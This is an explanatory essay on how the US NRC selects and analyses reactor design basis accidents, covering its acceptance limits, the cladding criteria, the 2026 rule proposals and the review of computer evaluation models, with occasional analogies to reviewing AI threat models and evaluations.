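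Part of the problem was the choice of limiting case. Analysts had concentrated on the largest pipe break, which empties the vessel fastest and requires the most from the emergency pumps, and a plant that could survive it seemed able to survive a small leak too. But a small leak is harder on operators because it develops over hours and gives them time to make mistakes, while a large break happens so quickly that only automatic equipment can respond. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, criticised this focus on large breaks. No acceptance criterion measured what an accident required of the operators. An AI threat model could have the same weakness if it analysed only the most skilled attacker and assumed that the result covered everyone else.

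After the accident, the NRC drew up an action plan and wrote many of the plan's requirements for new plants into 10 CFR 50.34(f). Regulatory Guide 1.206 still lists 18 items from the plan for the accident chapter. They include better methods for analysing small breaks, instruments that show when the core is losing its cooling, and a review of emergency procedures.

Another gap was that applicants did not have to consider what would happen if the control rods failed to drop and shut the reactor down. In the many events they did analyse, the rods always worked, because the shutdown system had several independent channels and the usual analysis assumes a single failure. But a common cause, such as a maintenance error, can disable all the channels together. NRC advisers had raised the issue by 1969. In February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, both circuit breakers that should have released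 the rods failed to open on an automatic signal. This happened twice in four days, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

The NRC issued a rule, 10 CFR 50.62, the following year. It requires pressurised-water reactors to have separate equipment that starts emergency feedwater and trips the turbine if the normal shutdown system fails. Some also need a second, different way to release the rods. Boiling-water reactors need other backups, including a system that injects a neutron absorber. These requirements came from studies of the plants operating at the time, so the NRC wants applicants with new designs or increased reactor power to check whether the measures are still sufficient. It asks them to analyse the shutdown failure alongside the other accidents, using realistic starting conditions.

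The list of AOOs also includes a loss of outside power. Plants have emergency diesel generators for this, usually at least two, and the single-failure assumption lets an applicant count on one of them. If they all fail, the plant is in a station blackout. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first large probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants, identified such blackouts as an important source of risk. A 1988 rule, 10 CFR 50.63, requires a plant to withstand a blackout for a specified time and then recover. The time depends on how reliable the plant's generators are, how often it is likely to lose outside power, and how long those losses are likely to last.

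At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and the diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of them and much of the equipment that distributed their power, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's analysis had included tsunamis, so a reviewer who only checked whether the hazard was listed would have found nothing missing. But the operator's latest estimate of the highest tsunami was too low, at about 6 metres, and a single wave disabled safeguards that analysts had treated as separate.

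In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a loss of all alternating-current power after an extreme external event, and in 2019 made the requirement permanent in 10 CFR 50.155. A plant needs a strategy to keep the fuel cool and the containment intact until outside help can take over, even if every reactor on the site is affected. The rule does not depend on predicting what causes the loss of power. But when the Commission approved the rule by three votes to two, the majority removed a requirement to protect the emergency equipment against the larger floods and earthquakes that operators had identified as possible when they reassessed their sites. The equipment only has to withstand the hazards in the plant's original design basis.

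In all four cases, the NRC added a rule after experience or a risk study had exposed the gap. Its task force on Fukushima gave a similar account of the regulatory system, saying that it dated from the 1960s and 1970s and that the agency had "supplemented [it] as necessary to address significant events or new issues" (quoted in the NEI's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development*, 2019).

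### Selection by calculated frequency

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, wrote the guidance NEI 18-04 for reactors other than light-water types. Few of these have operated commercially, so there is no long record to base a list of accidents to analyse on. Under NEI 18-04, the designer derives the list from a probabilistic risk assessment of the plant.

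The designer analyses whole event sequences, each of which includes the initiating event, the success or failure of each system that responds, and the final state of the plant. The designer then groups similar sequences, calculates how often each group would occur, and assigns the group to a frequency band.

| Category in NEI 18-04 | Calculated frequency of the sequence |
|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | At least once in 100 plant-years |
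| Design basis event | Between once in 100 and once in 10,000 plant-years |
| Beyond-design-basis event | Between once in 10,000 and once in 2 million plant-years |

The frequencies are for the whole plant, so the designer has to count accidents that affect more than one reactor at a site with several. If the uncertainty in a sequence's estimated frequency spans two categories, the designer assesses the sequence in both. Sequences rarer than once in 2 million years stay in the risk assessment, where the designer checks whether a small change in assumptions would cause a sudden jump in harm. For each design basis event, the designer also does a conservative analysis that relies only on safety-related equipment.

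This method would have made station blackout more prominent. Suppose a plant loses outside power three times in 100 years and each of its two generators fails to start once in 50 attempts. Under the traditional method, the loss of power is an AOO, and the applicant assumes that one generator fails. Under NEI 18-04, the designer also calculates the sequence in which both fail. If the failures are independent, both generators fail once in 2,500 attempts, so a blackout occurs about once in 83,000 years. This sequence falls in the lowest band of the table, and the designer must still evaluate it.

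In the same example, a blackout becomes nearly six times as likely if one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both machines, such as a flood. The calculated frequency therefore depends heavily on an assumption about shared causes, and data on those are scarce. The world's power reactors have together operated for only about 20,000 reactor-years, so experience cannot directly confirm a frequency of once in 2 million years. A risk assessment also includes only the sequences that its analysts have thought of.

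NEI wanted a process systematic enough for "different knowledgeable parties" to reach similar conclusions, which is a good test of any method for selecting accidents. The frequency bands help to meet this test because two analysts with the same risk assessment will sort its sequences the same way, but they may still disagree about what belongs in the assessment. In Regulatory Guide 1.233, the NRC endorsed a revised version of NEI 18-04 as one acceptable method, and TerraPower used that method for the sodium-cooled reactor it is developing in Wyoming.

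### The 2026 proposal to define design basis events

In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC acknowledged that the list in Chapter 15 had worked for large light-water reactors like those now operating but "can have limited applicability" to newer light-water designs and to other reactor types. It traced part of the problem to the lack of a general definition of "design basis events". The regulations define safety-related equipment by what it has to do during these events, but they do not say how to select them. The only definition of the term is in a rule on electrical equipment, and it does not formally apply elsewhere.

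The gap is expensive because safety-related equipment has to meet stricter requirements for quality assurance, testing and design, and each event on the list can add to the equipment that must meet them. A developer that adopts the standard list may pay to protect its plant against an accident that cannot happen in its design. The list may also omit an accident that can happen there.

The NRC would add definitions of design basis events and beyond-design-basis events to 10 CFR 50.2. A draft guide, DG-1454, gives the thresholds that separate them and describes how to identify and group initiating events and how thoroughly to analyse each category. Because the thresholds would be in guidance, an applicant could argue for different ones without an exemption. The definitions would apply to applications submitted 180 days or more after the rule takes effect, and existing plants could choose to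 adopt them.

DG-1454 sorts events mainly by the frequency of the initiating event, with some qualitative criteria, while NEI 18-04 uses the frequency of the whole sequence. The NRC explains that an applicant would usually need a full risk assessment, or something close to it, to calculate sequence frequencies, and Part 50 does not currently require one. Using initiating event frequencies fits the existing rules and adds no new burden. These frequencies are also easier to support with data, since plants lose outside power or trip their turbines often enough for analysts to count.

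But the frequency of an initiating event does not show how many safeguards might fail afterwards. Station blackout and failure to shut down both begin with common events and are rare only because several systems also have to fail. A method based on initiating events alone would have missed both. The NRC would keep its separate rules for them, so both would still be covered under the proposal. However, a new type of reactor could have its own dangerous combinations of failures, which an applicant would have to identify using the qualitative criteria in DG-1454.

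The definition of beyond-design-basis events would give the NRC a formal category for events that deserve some protection but not the full set of conservative assumptions and safety-related equipment. The NRC had first considered treating such events as design basis events, but decided from its experience with blackouts and shutdown failures that lighter treatment was enough. The definition could also remove events from consideration if they are not credible and no regulation specifically addresses them. This would save work on accidents that are practically impossible, but it would also make the judgment of what is credible more important. Until 1984, no regulation specifically addressed failure to shut down, so under this definition that event could have been excluded if it had been judged not credible.

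Whatever the list contains, applicants would still have to assume that a large amount of radioactive material escapes from the fuel, and show that the containment and other safety-related features would limit the dose to the public. For light-water reactors, the NRC bases the size of this release on a set of severe accident sequences and uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The applicant does not have to explain how the accident began, so the analysis gives some protection against unforeseen initiating events.

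## What the accident analysis must show

After listing the events, an applicant must show that the plant would stay within certain limits during each one. Section 15.0 of the review plan sets stricter limits for frequent events than for rare ones, so that risk stays roughly constant across events. The NRC's 2007 version of the section treats risk as an event's frequency multiplied by its consequences.

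The rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for how much harm different kinds of radiation do to the body. Suppose an event happens once in ten years and gives someone near the plant 0.1 rem. That averages 0.01 rem a year. An accident that gives the same person 25 rem has the same average if it happens once in 2,500 years. In the NRC's rules, 0.1 rem is the annual limit for a member of the public in normal operation, and 25 rem is the reference dose for the worst accidents in the design basis.

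The limits follow this principle only loosely, because there are only two sets of them for events whose frequencies differ widely. Steam generator tubes have ruptured several times at US plants, while the NRC estimates that the largest coolant pipes would break about once in 100,000 years at any one plant. Both are classed as postulated accidents, but if each gave the public the same dose, tube ruptures would pose far more risk.

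Many older plants have three sets of limits. Their licences divide AOOs into events of moderate frequency, which may happen several times in a plant's life, and infrequent events, which may happen once. The limits allow an infrequent event to damage a small fraction of the fuel. Three categories come closer to constant risk than two, but they create another boundary to argue about. When Westinghouse applied for approval of its AP1000 reactor, it classed a complete loss of coolant flow as infrequent, although the review plan treats it as moderately frequent. The NRC staff accepted the analysis because it met the stricter limits.

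### The basic limits

A figure of merit is a quantity that an analyst calculates and compares with a limit. Table 15.0-1 in the NRC's 2023 draft of Section 15.0 covers three figures of merit and adds a rule against escalation.

| | Anticipated operational occurrence | Postulated accident |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel performance | The fuel stays within its design limits, which protect the cladding | Some fuel may fail, but doses must stay within limits, the core must keep a known shape that water can cool, and the plant must reach a safe and stable condition |
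| Highest pressure in the coolant and main steam systems | ASME Service Level B | ASME Service Level C |
| Release of radioactivity | The limits in 10 CFR Part 20 | The reference dose in 10 CFR 50.34(a)(1), or a fraction of it |
| Escalation | The event must not become a postulated accident unless something else fails independently, and must not disable the coolant system or containment as barriers | The accident must not disable the systems the plant relies on to cope with it, including the coolant system and containment |

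For the fuel in a pressurised-water reactor, the main figure of merit is the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR). It shows how close the steam bubbles on a fuel rod's surface are to merging into an insulating film. DNBR is the heat flow that would produce this film divided by the actual heat flow at the same point on the rod. If the film would form at 1.5 megawatts per square metre and the rod gives off 1 megawatt per square metre, the ratio is 1.5.

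The limit on the ratio includes a margin above 1 because analysts cannot predict the film exactly. A rod at the limit must have at least a 95 per cent probability of avoiding the film, and the analyst must have 95 per cent confidence in that figure. Boiling-water reactors use a similar ratio based on the power of a whole fuel assembly. Other fuel limits keep the centre of the pellets from melting and the cladding from stretching until it fails.

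In a postulated accident, a fuel rod may fall below the DNBR limit, but under the 2007 criteria the analyst must then assume that the rod has failed and include the radioactive gas inside it in the dose calculation. An applicant can therefore accept more fuel damage only if the plant can contain what the fuel releases.

The pressure limits come from the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). At Service Level B, equipment must not suffer damage that needs repair. At Level C, it must not fail, but it may deform enough to need inspection or repair before reuse. For AOOs, the 2007 text sets the limit at 110 per cent of design pressure. The plan's section on feedwater pipe breaks allows 120 per cent for the least likely breaks.

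The rule on escalation keeps the frequency categories valid. If a common event could set off a large pipe break, the break would be as common as the event, and the looser limits for rare accidents would no longer make sense. The rule is meant to prevent sequences like the one at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve jammed open after a routine loss of feedwater.

The NRC's list of Chapter 15 sections, last updated in October 2023, shows this version as a draft and the 2007 revision as the latest final one. The staff described the draft mainly as a format update, but it also changes some of the criteria. The 2007 criteria for AOOs had no separate limit on releases, and the draft adds one by citing Part 20. The draft also drops the written criteria for the older category of infrequent events, although reviewers would still judge an existing plant by the categories in its own licence.

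A plant with passive safety systems would also have to reach a safe and stable condition and stay there for at least 72 hours without operator action or non-safety-related power. It would need enough equipment and supplies on site for seven days. The reviewer would also check that every figure of merit was moving in the right direction, since a plant could meet all its limits at 72 hours and still be on course to exceed them later.

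### One event worked through

The NRC's 2004 evaluation of the AP1000, the design later built at Vogtle, shows how a reviewer applies these limits. One event it covers is an AOO in which the plant's equipment loses power because the outside grid fails and the main generator stops. The coolant pumps slow down and the steam generators remove less heat, so the coolant gets hotter and its pressure rises. The reactor shuts down, and a passive heat exchanger begins to transfer the remaining heat to a large tank of water inside the containment.

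Westinghouse made several assumptions that worsened the calculated result. It assumed that the reactor started at 102 per cent of its rated power and that one of the two valves that let water flow through the heat exchanger failed to open. It also assumed that electrical power failed when the reactor shut down, by which time the steam generators had lost some of the water that would have absorbed heat. The analysis included help only from safety-related equipment.

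| Figure of merit | Calculated result | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest coolant pressure | About 2,500 pounds per square inch (psi), up from 2,250 | About 2,750 psi, or 110 per cent of design pressure | About 250 psi |
| Lowest DNBR | Above the limit; the discussion of this event gives no value | The design's DNBR safety limit | Positive, but not stated |
| Water level in the pressuriser | The pressuriser does not fill | It must not fill | Not stated |
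| Long-term heat removal | The heat exchanger can remove the decay heat | It must keep up with the decay heat | Not stated |

The pressuriser is a tank that controls the coolant's pressure, normally by holding a cushion of steam above the water. If it filled with water, some could pass through safety valves meant for steam and leave one stuck open. Checking the water level therefore helps show that the event would not escalate into a loss of coolant. The discussion of this event gives no separate dose result, but with the cladding intact, very little radioactivity could escape from the fuel.

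The staff asked Westinghouse to justify one input, its figures for how well the heat exchanger would transfer heat at low flow, after the pumps had stopped. Westinghouse showed that the flow and temperature stayed within the range covered by its tests. The peak pressure was slightly above that range, which ended at about 2,300 psi, but Westinghouse said that pressure affects heat transfer in liquid water much less than temperature does. It also repeated the calculation with heat transfer on the coolant side cut by 25 per cent. The peak came later but was hardly any higher, and the staff found the analysis acceptable.

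A reader of the evaluation can check the pressure margin but not the fuel margin, because the staff published only its conclusion for DNBR. Meeting the acceptance criteria does not depend on how large the margin is, so a peak pressure of 2,700 psi would also have passed, provided the staff trusted the calculation.

In some postulated accidents, the plant still meets the main AOO limits, even though these accidents are much rarer than AOOs and are allowed looser limits. Westinghouse also analysed one such accident, a complete break of a main steam pipe, and calculated that coolant pressure would stay below 110 per cent of design pressure and the DNBR would stay above its limit.

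### The dose limits

For postulated accidents, 10 CFR 50.34(a)(1) requires the applicant to calculate the dose to two hypothetical people, neither of whom should receive more than 25 rem. One stands at the edge of the exclusion area, the land the operator controls around the reactor, for the worst two hours of the release. The other stays at the outer edge of the low population zone, a larger area where few people live, until the whole radioactive cloud has passed.

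The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, including medical scans. The NRC estimates that each rem adds about 1 in 2,500 to a radiation worker's chance of dying of cancer. On that basis, 25 rem would add about one percentage point to a lifetime risk of around 20 per cent. A dose of 25 rem is well below the 70 to 100 rem or so at which radiation sickness begins, for the types of radiation that matter most here. The regulation describes 25 rem as a reference value for judging a plant's design, not as an acceptable dose to the public in an emergency.

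Section 15.0.3 of the review plan, which dates from 2007, applies lower limits to accidents that are more likely or that should release less.

| Accident | Dose limit | Share of the reference dose |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of coolant, with a large release from the fuel | 25 rem | All of it |
| Control rod ejected from a pressurised-water reactor or dropped from the core of a boiling-water reactor | 6.3 rem | A quarter |
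| Fuel assembly dropped during handling | 6.3 rem | A quarter |
| Coolant pump seizes | 2.5 rem | A tenth |
| Small coolant line breaks outside the containment | 2.5 rem | A tenth |
| Steam generator tube ruptures, or main steam pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor | 25 rem or 2.5 rem | All or a tenth, depending on the iodine in the coolant |

The last row applies the idea of constant risk within a single accident. Fuel rods with small defects leak radioactive iodine into the coolant, and a sudden change in power or pressure can make the amount spike for a few hours. If the tube rupture itself causes the spike, the limit is 2.5 rem. If the analyst assumes that an unrelated spike had already happened when the tube ruptured, the limit is 25 rem, because that coincidence is much less likely.

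For a loss of coolant, applicants must calculate the dose from a large assumed release, even if the emergency cooling would have kept the core from melting. The NRC's draft guide *Alternative Radiological Source Terms for Evaluating Design-Basis Accidents at Nuclear Power Reactors* (2026) explains that these accidents "are not intended to be actual event sequences". An applicant therefore analyses the same pipe break twice, under contradictory assumptions. In one analysis, the applicant assumes that the cooling works and must show that the fuel stays coolable. In the other, the applicant assumes that the core melts and must show that the containment limits the dose.

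Control room operators have their own dose limit, because they must be able to stay and manage the accident. General Design Criterion 19 sets it at 5 rem for newer plants and for older ones that have adopted the current method. The NRC's July 2026 reactor proposal would raise the limit to 10 rem, and up to 25 rem if the applicant could justify it. The agency argues that even 25 rem is far too low to make operators ill while they work and would add only a small long-term cancer risk.

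### The five limits for a loss of coolant

When coolant escapes through a broken pipe, the emergency cooling system must replace it before the fuel is badly damaged. The Atomic Energy Commission set five limits for this accident in 10 CFR 50.46(b), which took effect in 1974. These limits apply in addition to those for other postulated accidents.

| What the rule covers | Limit | Physical reason |
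|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,200°F (1,204°C) | Hotter cladding reacts faster with steam and becomes brittle |
| Oxidation of the cladding | 17 per cent of its original thickness at any point | Heavily oxidised cladding can shatter when cold water reaches it |
| Hydrogen | 1 per cent of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted | Hydrogen can burn or explode in the containment |
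| Shape of the core | It must remain coolable | Swollen tubes or a heap of loose pellets can block the flow of water |
| Long-term cooling | The core must stay at an acceptably low temperature for as long as its radioactivity requires | Fission products keep producing heat long after shutdown |

The first three limits concern one chemical reaction. Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam, forms a layer of oxide, and gives off hydrogen and heat. The heat speeds up the reaction. Some of the oxygen also moves into the metal under the oxide and makes it brittle. When emergency water floods the core, the cladding tubes cool suddenly, and brittle ones may break into pieces and drop their pellets.

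For a tube wall about 0.6 millimetres thick, the oxidation limit corresponds to about 0.1 millimetres of metal. A core with 20 tonnes of zirconium cladding would produce about 880 kilograms of hydrogen if all the cladding reacted, and the hydrogen limit for that core would be about 9 kilograms. Nearly half the cladding is thought to have reacted at Three Mile Island. These criteria don't cover an accident that severe, and other rules deal with the hydrogen from a melting core.

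The temperature and oxidation limits were meant to keep the pellets inside their tubes and the tubes in an orderly array that water could cool. In its 1973 opinion on the rule, the Atomic Energy Commission said the separate requirement for a coolable shape should be unnecessary if the plant met those two limits. According to the NRC, the Commission kept the requirement because a coolable shape was the basic objective of the limits.

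This turned out to be useful, because a general objective can still apply when a numerical limit no longer serves its purpose. Reviewers of AI threat models could use a similar arrangement. For example, if a criterion set a maximum score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and also stated the objective behind it, a reviewer could object to a system that stayed within that limit but could still help someone make a weapon.

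### How the cladding limits went out of date

The 17 per cent limit came from experiments on the cladding of the early 1970s, when fuel spent less time in the reactor. Operators now get much more energy from each tonne of uranium (a higher "burnup"). During this longer use, the outside of the cladding slowly corrodes in the water, and the metal absorbs some of the hydrogen this produces.

In 1997 the NRC began researching how such cladding would behave in an accident, with experiments at Argonne National Laboratory and joint work in Russia and Norway. Researchers heated samples in steam, cooled them, and tested whether the metal could still bend without breaking. They found that absorbed hydrogen speeds up the damage done by oxygen. Cladding that had absorbed a lot of hydrogen could become brittle before it reached 17 per cent oxidation, even if it stayed below 2,200°F.

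The programme also found problems that were not anticipated when the rule was written. Oxygen can enter the cladding from the inside, where the fuel has bonded to it. After enough time in hot steam, the protective oxide can also crack, which speeds up oxidation and lets more hydrogen into the metal. How soon this happens depends on the alloy and the smoothness of its manufactured surface, so a single number cannot cover every type of cladding equally well.

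The agency's researchers recommended new criteria in 2008. In March 2016 the staff sent the Commission a draft final rule, 10 CFR 50.46c, which would have reflected these findings and extended the rule to other types of fuel and cladding. The Commission held the draft until April 2024, then returned it and told the staff to take more account of risk, to deal with related fuel problems at the same time, and to consider whether limits such as cladding temperature belonged in a regulation.

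The 17 per cent limit remained law throughout this period. NRC staff also carried out annual safety assessments to check that operating plants still gave reasonable assurance of adequate protection. These assessments are some evidence that the delay did not leave plants unsafe. But a member of the public who read only the regulation would not have known that meeting its limits might leave the cladding brittle.

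One related problem was that fuel pellets can crumble. Experiments in the early 1980s showed fragments settling into the swollen part of a tube. The NRC decided that the pessimistic assumptions in its standard calculations more than covered the extra heat there, and it dropped the issue in 1995. In 2006, researchers at Norway's Halden reactor tested a piece of fuel with a burnup well above the American limit. Its cladding burst, and a large amount of fuel came out. More than 40 per cent of the fuel in the sample had turned almost to powder.

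Neither the temperature limit nor the oxidation limit prevents this, because the cladding can swell and burst while it is still flexible. The requirement for a coolable shape does address it, since loose fuel might collect where water cannot cool it. In 2015 the NRC staff found "no imminent safety concern" for operating reactors, partly because plants kept their fuel below the burnup at which large losses were expected. The issue became more pressing when companies began planning to use fuel for longer.

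In 2022, Ralph Meyer, a former NRC fuel researcher, formally petitioned the agency to replace its temperature and oxidation limits with a limit on how many fuel rods could burst. Under his proposal, no more than 1 per cent could burst after a small pipe break and no more than 10 per cent after a large one. He said German regulators already required plants to meet these limits. He also argued that the usual explanations for the American limits were partly wrong, since the temperature limit did not prevent a runaway reaction and the loss of thickness was not what made cladding brittle.

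His proposal had the advantage of limiting the event that lets fuel escape. However, he acknowledged that the percentages rested on engineering judgment and that research should give them a firmer basis. Westinghouse, the fuel supplier Framatome, a group of plant owners and NEI all opposed the petition. The NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) records that the agency rejected the petition because it preferred an approach based on risk and performance to another set of fixed limits.

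### The 2026 proposal on emergency cooling

The July 2026 proposal includes that approach as a new voluntary rule, 10 CFR 50.46a. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows that the agency had by then merged a separate project on more highly enriched fuel into the wider reactor rule, which is why that rule includes the cladding limits.

Section 50.46a would set two main requirements for emergency cooling. The fuel must stay coolable during and after the accident, and the plant must be able to remove its heat for as long as necessary. The applicant would also need NRC-approved limits for its particular fuel, covering damage to the cladding, combustible gas and long-term cooling. A draft guide, DG-1263, would give acceptable limits for the usual uranium fuel in zirconium cladding. It keeps the maximum temperature at 2,200°F, though some cladding might need a lower limit. The oxidation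 limit would depend on how much hydrogen the cladding has absorbed.

Moving these numbers into guidance would make them easier to update. A company with a new cladding material could justify different limits without an exemption, and the NRC could respond to new research without changing a regulation. But the numbers would no longer be binding by themselves, so much would depend on how firmly the staff held applicants to the two general requirements when someone proposed a weaker limit.

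The proposal would also change the NRC's position on escaped fuel. Since 1973 the agency has taken a coolable core to mean one whose fuel pellets stay inside their rods. Under the proposal, an applicant could argue that some escaped fuel would still be coolable, wherever it ended up. The NRC accepts that nobody has yet developed the detailed models and tests to support such an argument, though simple calculations with pessimistic assumptions may be possible. Widespread shattering of the cladding and melting of the fuel would remain unacceptable.

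A plant that met the updated cladding limits could use a more lenient analysis for the largest pipe breaks, which the NRC would treat as beyond-design-basis events because they are so rare. The analyst could use realistic assumptions, assume that outside power is available, and rely on some equipment that is not safety-related. For smaller breaks, the analysis would still have to show a high probability, normally 95 per cent, that the plant would stay within the limits. This would bring the treatment of large breaks closer to the principle of constant risk, if the estimates of their frequency are right. The NRC checked these estimates against operating experience and new calculations, but the estimates still depend on models and expert judgment because no such break has happened at a US plant.

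Plants that did not adopt 50.46a could keep the old limits, including the 17 per cent limit on cladding oxidation. The NRC expects to need little further action if most of the industry adopts the new rule. But an owner that gains little from the easier treatment of large breaks has little reason to accept stricter cladding limits, and the NRC would still have to decide what to require of that owner.

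A July timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave 29 December 2026 as the planned date for the final rule. Until a final rule takes effect, light-water plants with standard zirconium cladding must still meet the limits that the Atomic Energy Commission wrote more than fifty years ago, unless they get an exemption.

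## How the calculations must be done

Applicants use computer models to calculate nearly every figure they compare with these limits, because they can't break the largest pipe of a working reactor to measure the cladding temperature. If a model calculates a peak of 2,000°F but could be wrong by 300 degrees, the applicant has not shown that the plant meets the 2,200°F limit for a loss of coolant. The reviewer must therefore find both the method and the result acceptable.

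Section 15.0.2 of the review plan, the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), contains the instructions for these calculations. It covers the evaluation model, the set of computer codes, inputs and assumptions that an applicant uses together to calculate an accident. Two applicants who run the same code with different assumptions have different evaluation models.

A companion document, Regulatory Guide 1.203, describes how applicants can develop a model. Its 20 steps fall into four groups: decide what the model has to calculate, collect experiments to test it against, build it, and test it. If the model is inadequate, the developer goes back to an earlier step. Section 15.0.2 lists, under six headings, what the reviewer should check in the finished model.

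### The six areas of review

The documentation must describe the accident, the theory behind the model, the tests of the model and how to choose its inputs. A qualified engineer should be able to follow it without asking the people who wrote it. The user manual must also warn against settings that do not suit a particular accident, because two competent analysts can get different answers from the same code if they are free to choose the settings.

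The second area is the evaluation model, which must represent every phenomenon and component that matters in the accident. Most codes start from equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. These equations are exact, but there are more unknowns than equations. Developers supply the missing equations, called closure relationships. These are often formulas fitted to experiments, such as one for how fast heat passes from a hot tube into steam.

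Each closure relationship holds only within a certain range, and the reviewer checks that the accident stays inside it. The NRC gives the example of Newton's law of cooling, which leaves out radiant heat. A code that relies on this law will give wrong results when radiant heat matters, even though the code's main equations are still valid. The staff's question about the AP1000's heat exchanger at low flow concerned this kind of limit.

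Section 15.0.2 calls for a model's predictions to be reasonably good but sets no maximum error. How imprecise they can be depends on how much uncertainty is acceptable in the final result.

In the third area, accident scenario identification, the developer takes one accident and ranks the physical phenomena in it by their effect on the figures of merit. Despite its name, this area does not cover choosing which accidents to analyse. A panel of specialists usually does the ranking in a "phenomena identification and ranking table". High-ranked phenomena need accurate models and detailed testing, while low-ranked ones can have cruder models. The NRC warns that the early rounds can be subjective and wants developers to repeat the ranking as results come in. The ranking determines what the developer tests, so a mistake in it can affect the whole analysis.

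The fourth area, code assessment, compares the model with experiments. Separate effects tests isolate one phenomenon, such as the cooling of a bundle of hot rods as water rises around them. Integral effects tests use a small version of the whole cooling system to check whether the code predicts how the system's parts interact. The NRC requires both kinds of test. Its 2013 draft for the mPower small modular reactor, also titled *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*, requires such testing only where existing knowledge and data are insufficient.

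Test rigs are nearly always smaller than reactors, which distorts the results. For example, a small vessel has more wall per litre of water, so heat from the metal affects the water more than in a full-size reactor. The developer has to identify these distortions and work out how they affect the comparison between the model and the test data. Records from real plants can support the assessment, but the plants usually have too few instruments to test individual parts of a model.

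A code can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. In one study that the NRC cites, a code predicted the peak cladding temperature well as water refilled the core after a large pipe break, but mispredicted how much of the core's coolant was steam, which strongly affects that temperature. Two errors had cancelled out, and they might not cancel in a full-sized plant. Reviewers therefore check the code against all the important measurements from a test, including those with no limit of their own.

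The developer must run all these comparisons on the frozen version of the model that it submits for review, with the same options it uses for the plant. The NRC explains that even small changes can affect results that nobody expected them to affect. AI developers could adopt this rule fairly easily. A test of an earlier version of an AI system, or of one with different safeguards, would count only if the developer explained why the result still applied.

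The fifth area is uncertainty analysis. The combined uncertainty from the code and from its use on a particular plant must be smaller than the design margin. If the calculated temperature is 1,900°F and the limit is 2,200°F, the margin is 300 degrees, so the uncertainty must be less than that. The NRC requires a complete uncertainty analysis only for realistic calculations of a loss of coolant. For most other events, the applicant can use "suitably conservative" inputs instead.

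The last area is quality assurance. The developer must control changes to the code, record errors and correct them, and the reviewer should confirm that independent experts examined the model at key steps. For emergency cooling calculations, 10 CFR 50.46 also requires owners to report errors to the NRC. A change or error is significant if it moves the calculated peak cladding temperature by more than 50°F. Smaller ones add up regardless of direction, so corrections of plus 30°F and minus 30°F count as 60°F instead of canceling out. The NRC's proposed 50.46a would keep this test but give owners 60 days instead of 30 to report a significant error.

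### Conservative assumptions

Most calculations in the accident chapter deliberately make the outcome look worse than the analyst expects. Three rules do much of this work.

Under the single-failure assumption, one piece of safety equipment fails in addition to the initiating event, and the analyst must choose the piece whose loss does the most harm. If one cause disables several components, they count as a single failure. The failure that disables the most equipment may not do the most harm. After a large pipe break, losing a diesel generator stops half the emergency pumps, but it may also stop sprays that cool the containment. Without those sprays, the pressure in the containment stays higher, which helps water refill the core. Losing one pump while all the sprays keep running can therefore leave the fuel hotter.

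The operating licence allows power, temperature, pressure and water levels to vary within set ranges. The analyst must assume that the accident begins with the worst values within those ranges, and must allow for errors in the instruments.

Under the remaining rule, the analyst can generally count only on safety-related equipment that the owner has qualified to work in the heat, steam and radiation of the accident. The analyst can count on operators only for actions they would have time to carry out.

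Together these rules let an applicant show that a plant is safe without knowing exactly how uncertain the calculation is. But a conservative assumption in one part of a model does not make the whole model conservative. The NRC says that a conservative heat transfer formula cannot justify a claim about the overall result, because other parts of the model may be optimistic. An applicant who wants a lighter review because its model is conservative has to measure how conservative the complete model is.

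The July 2026 proposal would relax these rules for the largest pipe breaks. Besides allowing the realistic methods already described, the NRC would no longer require plants that adopt 50.46a to assume a single failure in these accidents. The proposal would change six General Design Criteria to match, including those on electrical power and emergency cooling. A plant could then meet the limits for such a break with a calculation that depends on every emergency pump working.

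### Appendix K and realistic methods

An applicant can calculate a loss of coolant in two ways. The older way follows Appendix K to 10 CFR Part 50, which the Atomic Energy Commission wrote along with the five limits in 50.46. Appendix K prescribes many of the assumptions and some of the formulas. In 1988, after years of experiments, the NRC also began to accept realistic calculations that include an estimate of their uncertainty, a method that engineers call "best estimate plus uncertainty".

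| | Appendix K | Best estimate plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Physical models | The regulation prescribes several of them | The applicant chooses them and justifies them with experiments |
| Heat from fission products | 120 per cent of the value in a draft standard from 1971 | A realistic value with a range of uncertainty |
| Uncertainty in the code | The applicant does not have to calculate it | The applicant must calculate it |
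| Condition for passing | The calculated result is within the limits | There is a high probability that the plant would stay within the limits |

Appendix K is easier to review, because a reviewer can check many of its requirements one by one. Its main weakness is that the result doesn't show the true margin. A plant with a calculated peak of 2,150°F might actually reach only 1,500°F. Unrealistic assumptions can also misrepresent how the accident would develop, which matters if engineers use the same calculation to write emergency procedures.

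Realistic calculations usually give lower temperatures, and some owners have used the difference to justify running their reactors at higher power. But removing excess margin can be unsafe. In 2002, when NRC researchers considered allowing a more realistic figure for fission product heat in Appendix K, they found that the extra 20 per cent also compensated for effects that some models left out, such as emergency water boiling in the reactor vessel before it reached the core. The agency could not safely change the figure without also correcting the optimistic assumptions.

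### The 59 runs behind a 95/95 statement

For a realistic calculation, analysts usually take a "high probability" of staying within the limits to mean 95 per cent probability with 95 per cent confidence (95/95), the same standard as for the DNBR. A common way to meet it uses a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

The analyst lists the uncertain inputs, such as the heat in the fuel and the rate at which steam cools the cladding, and gives each one a range of values and a probability for each part of the range. The computer draws a random value for every input and simulates the accident. It repeats this many times, and the analyst takes the highest peak temperature from all the runs.

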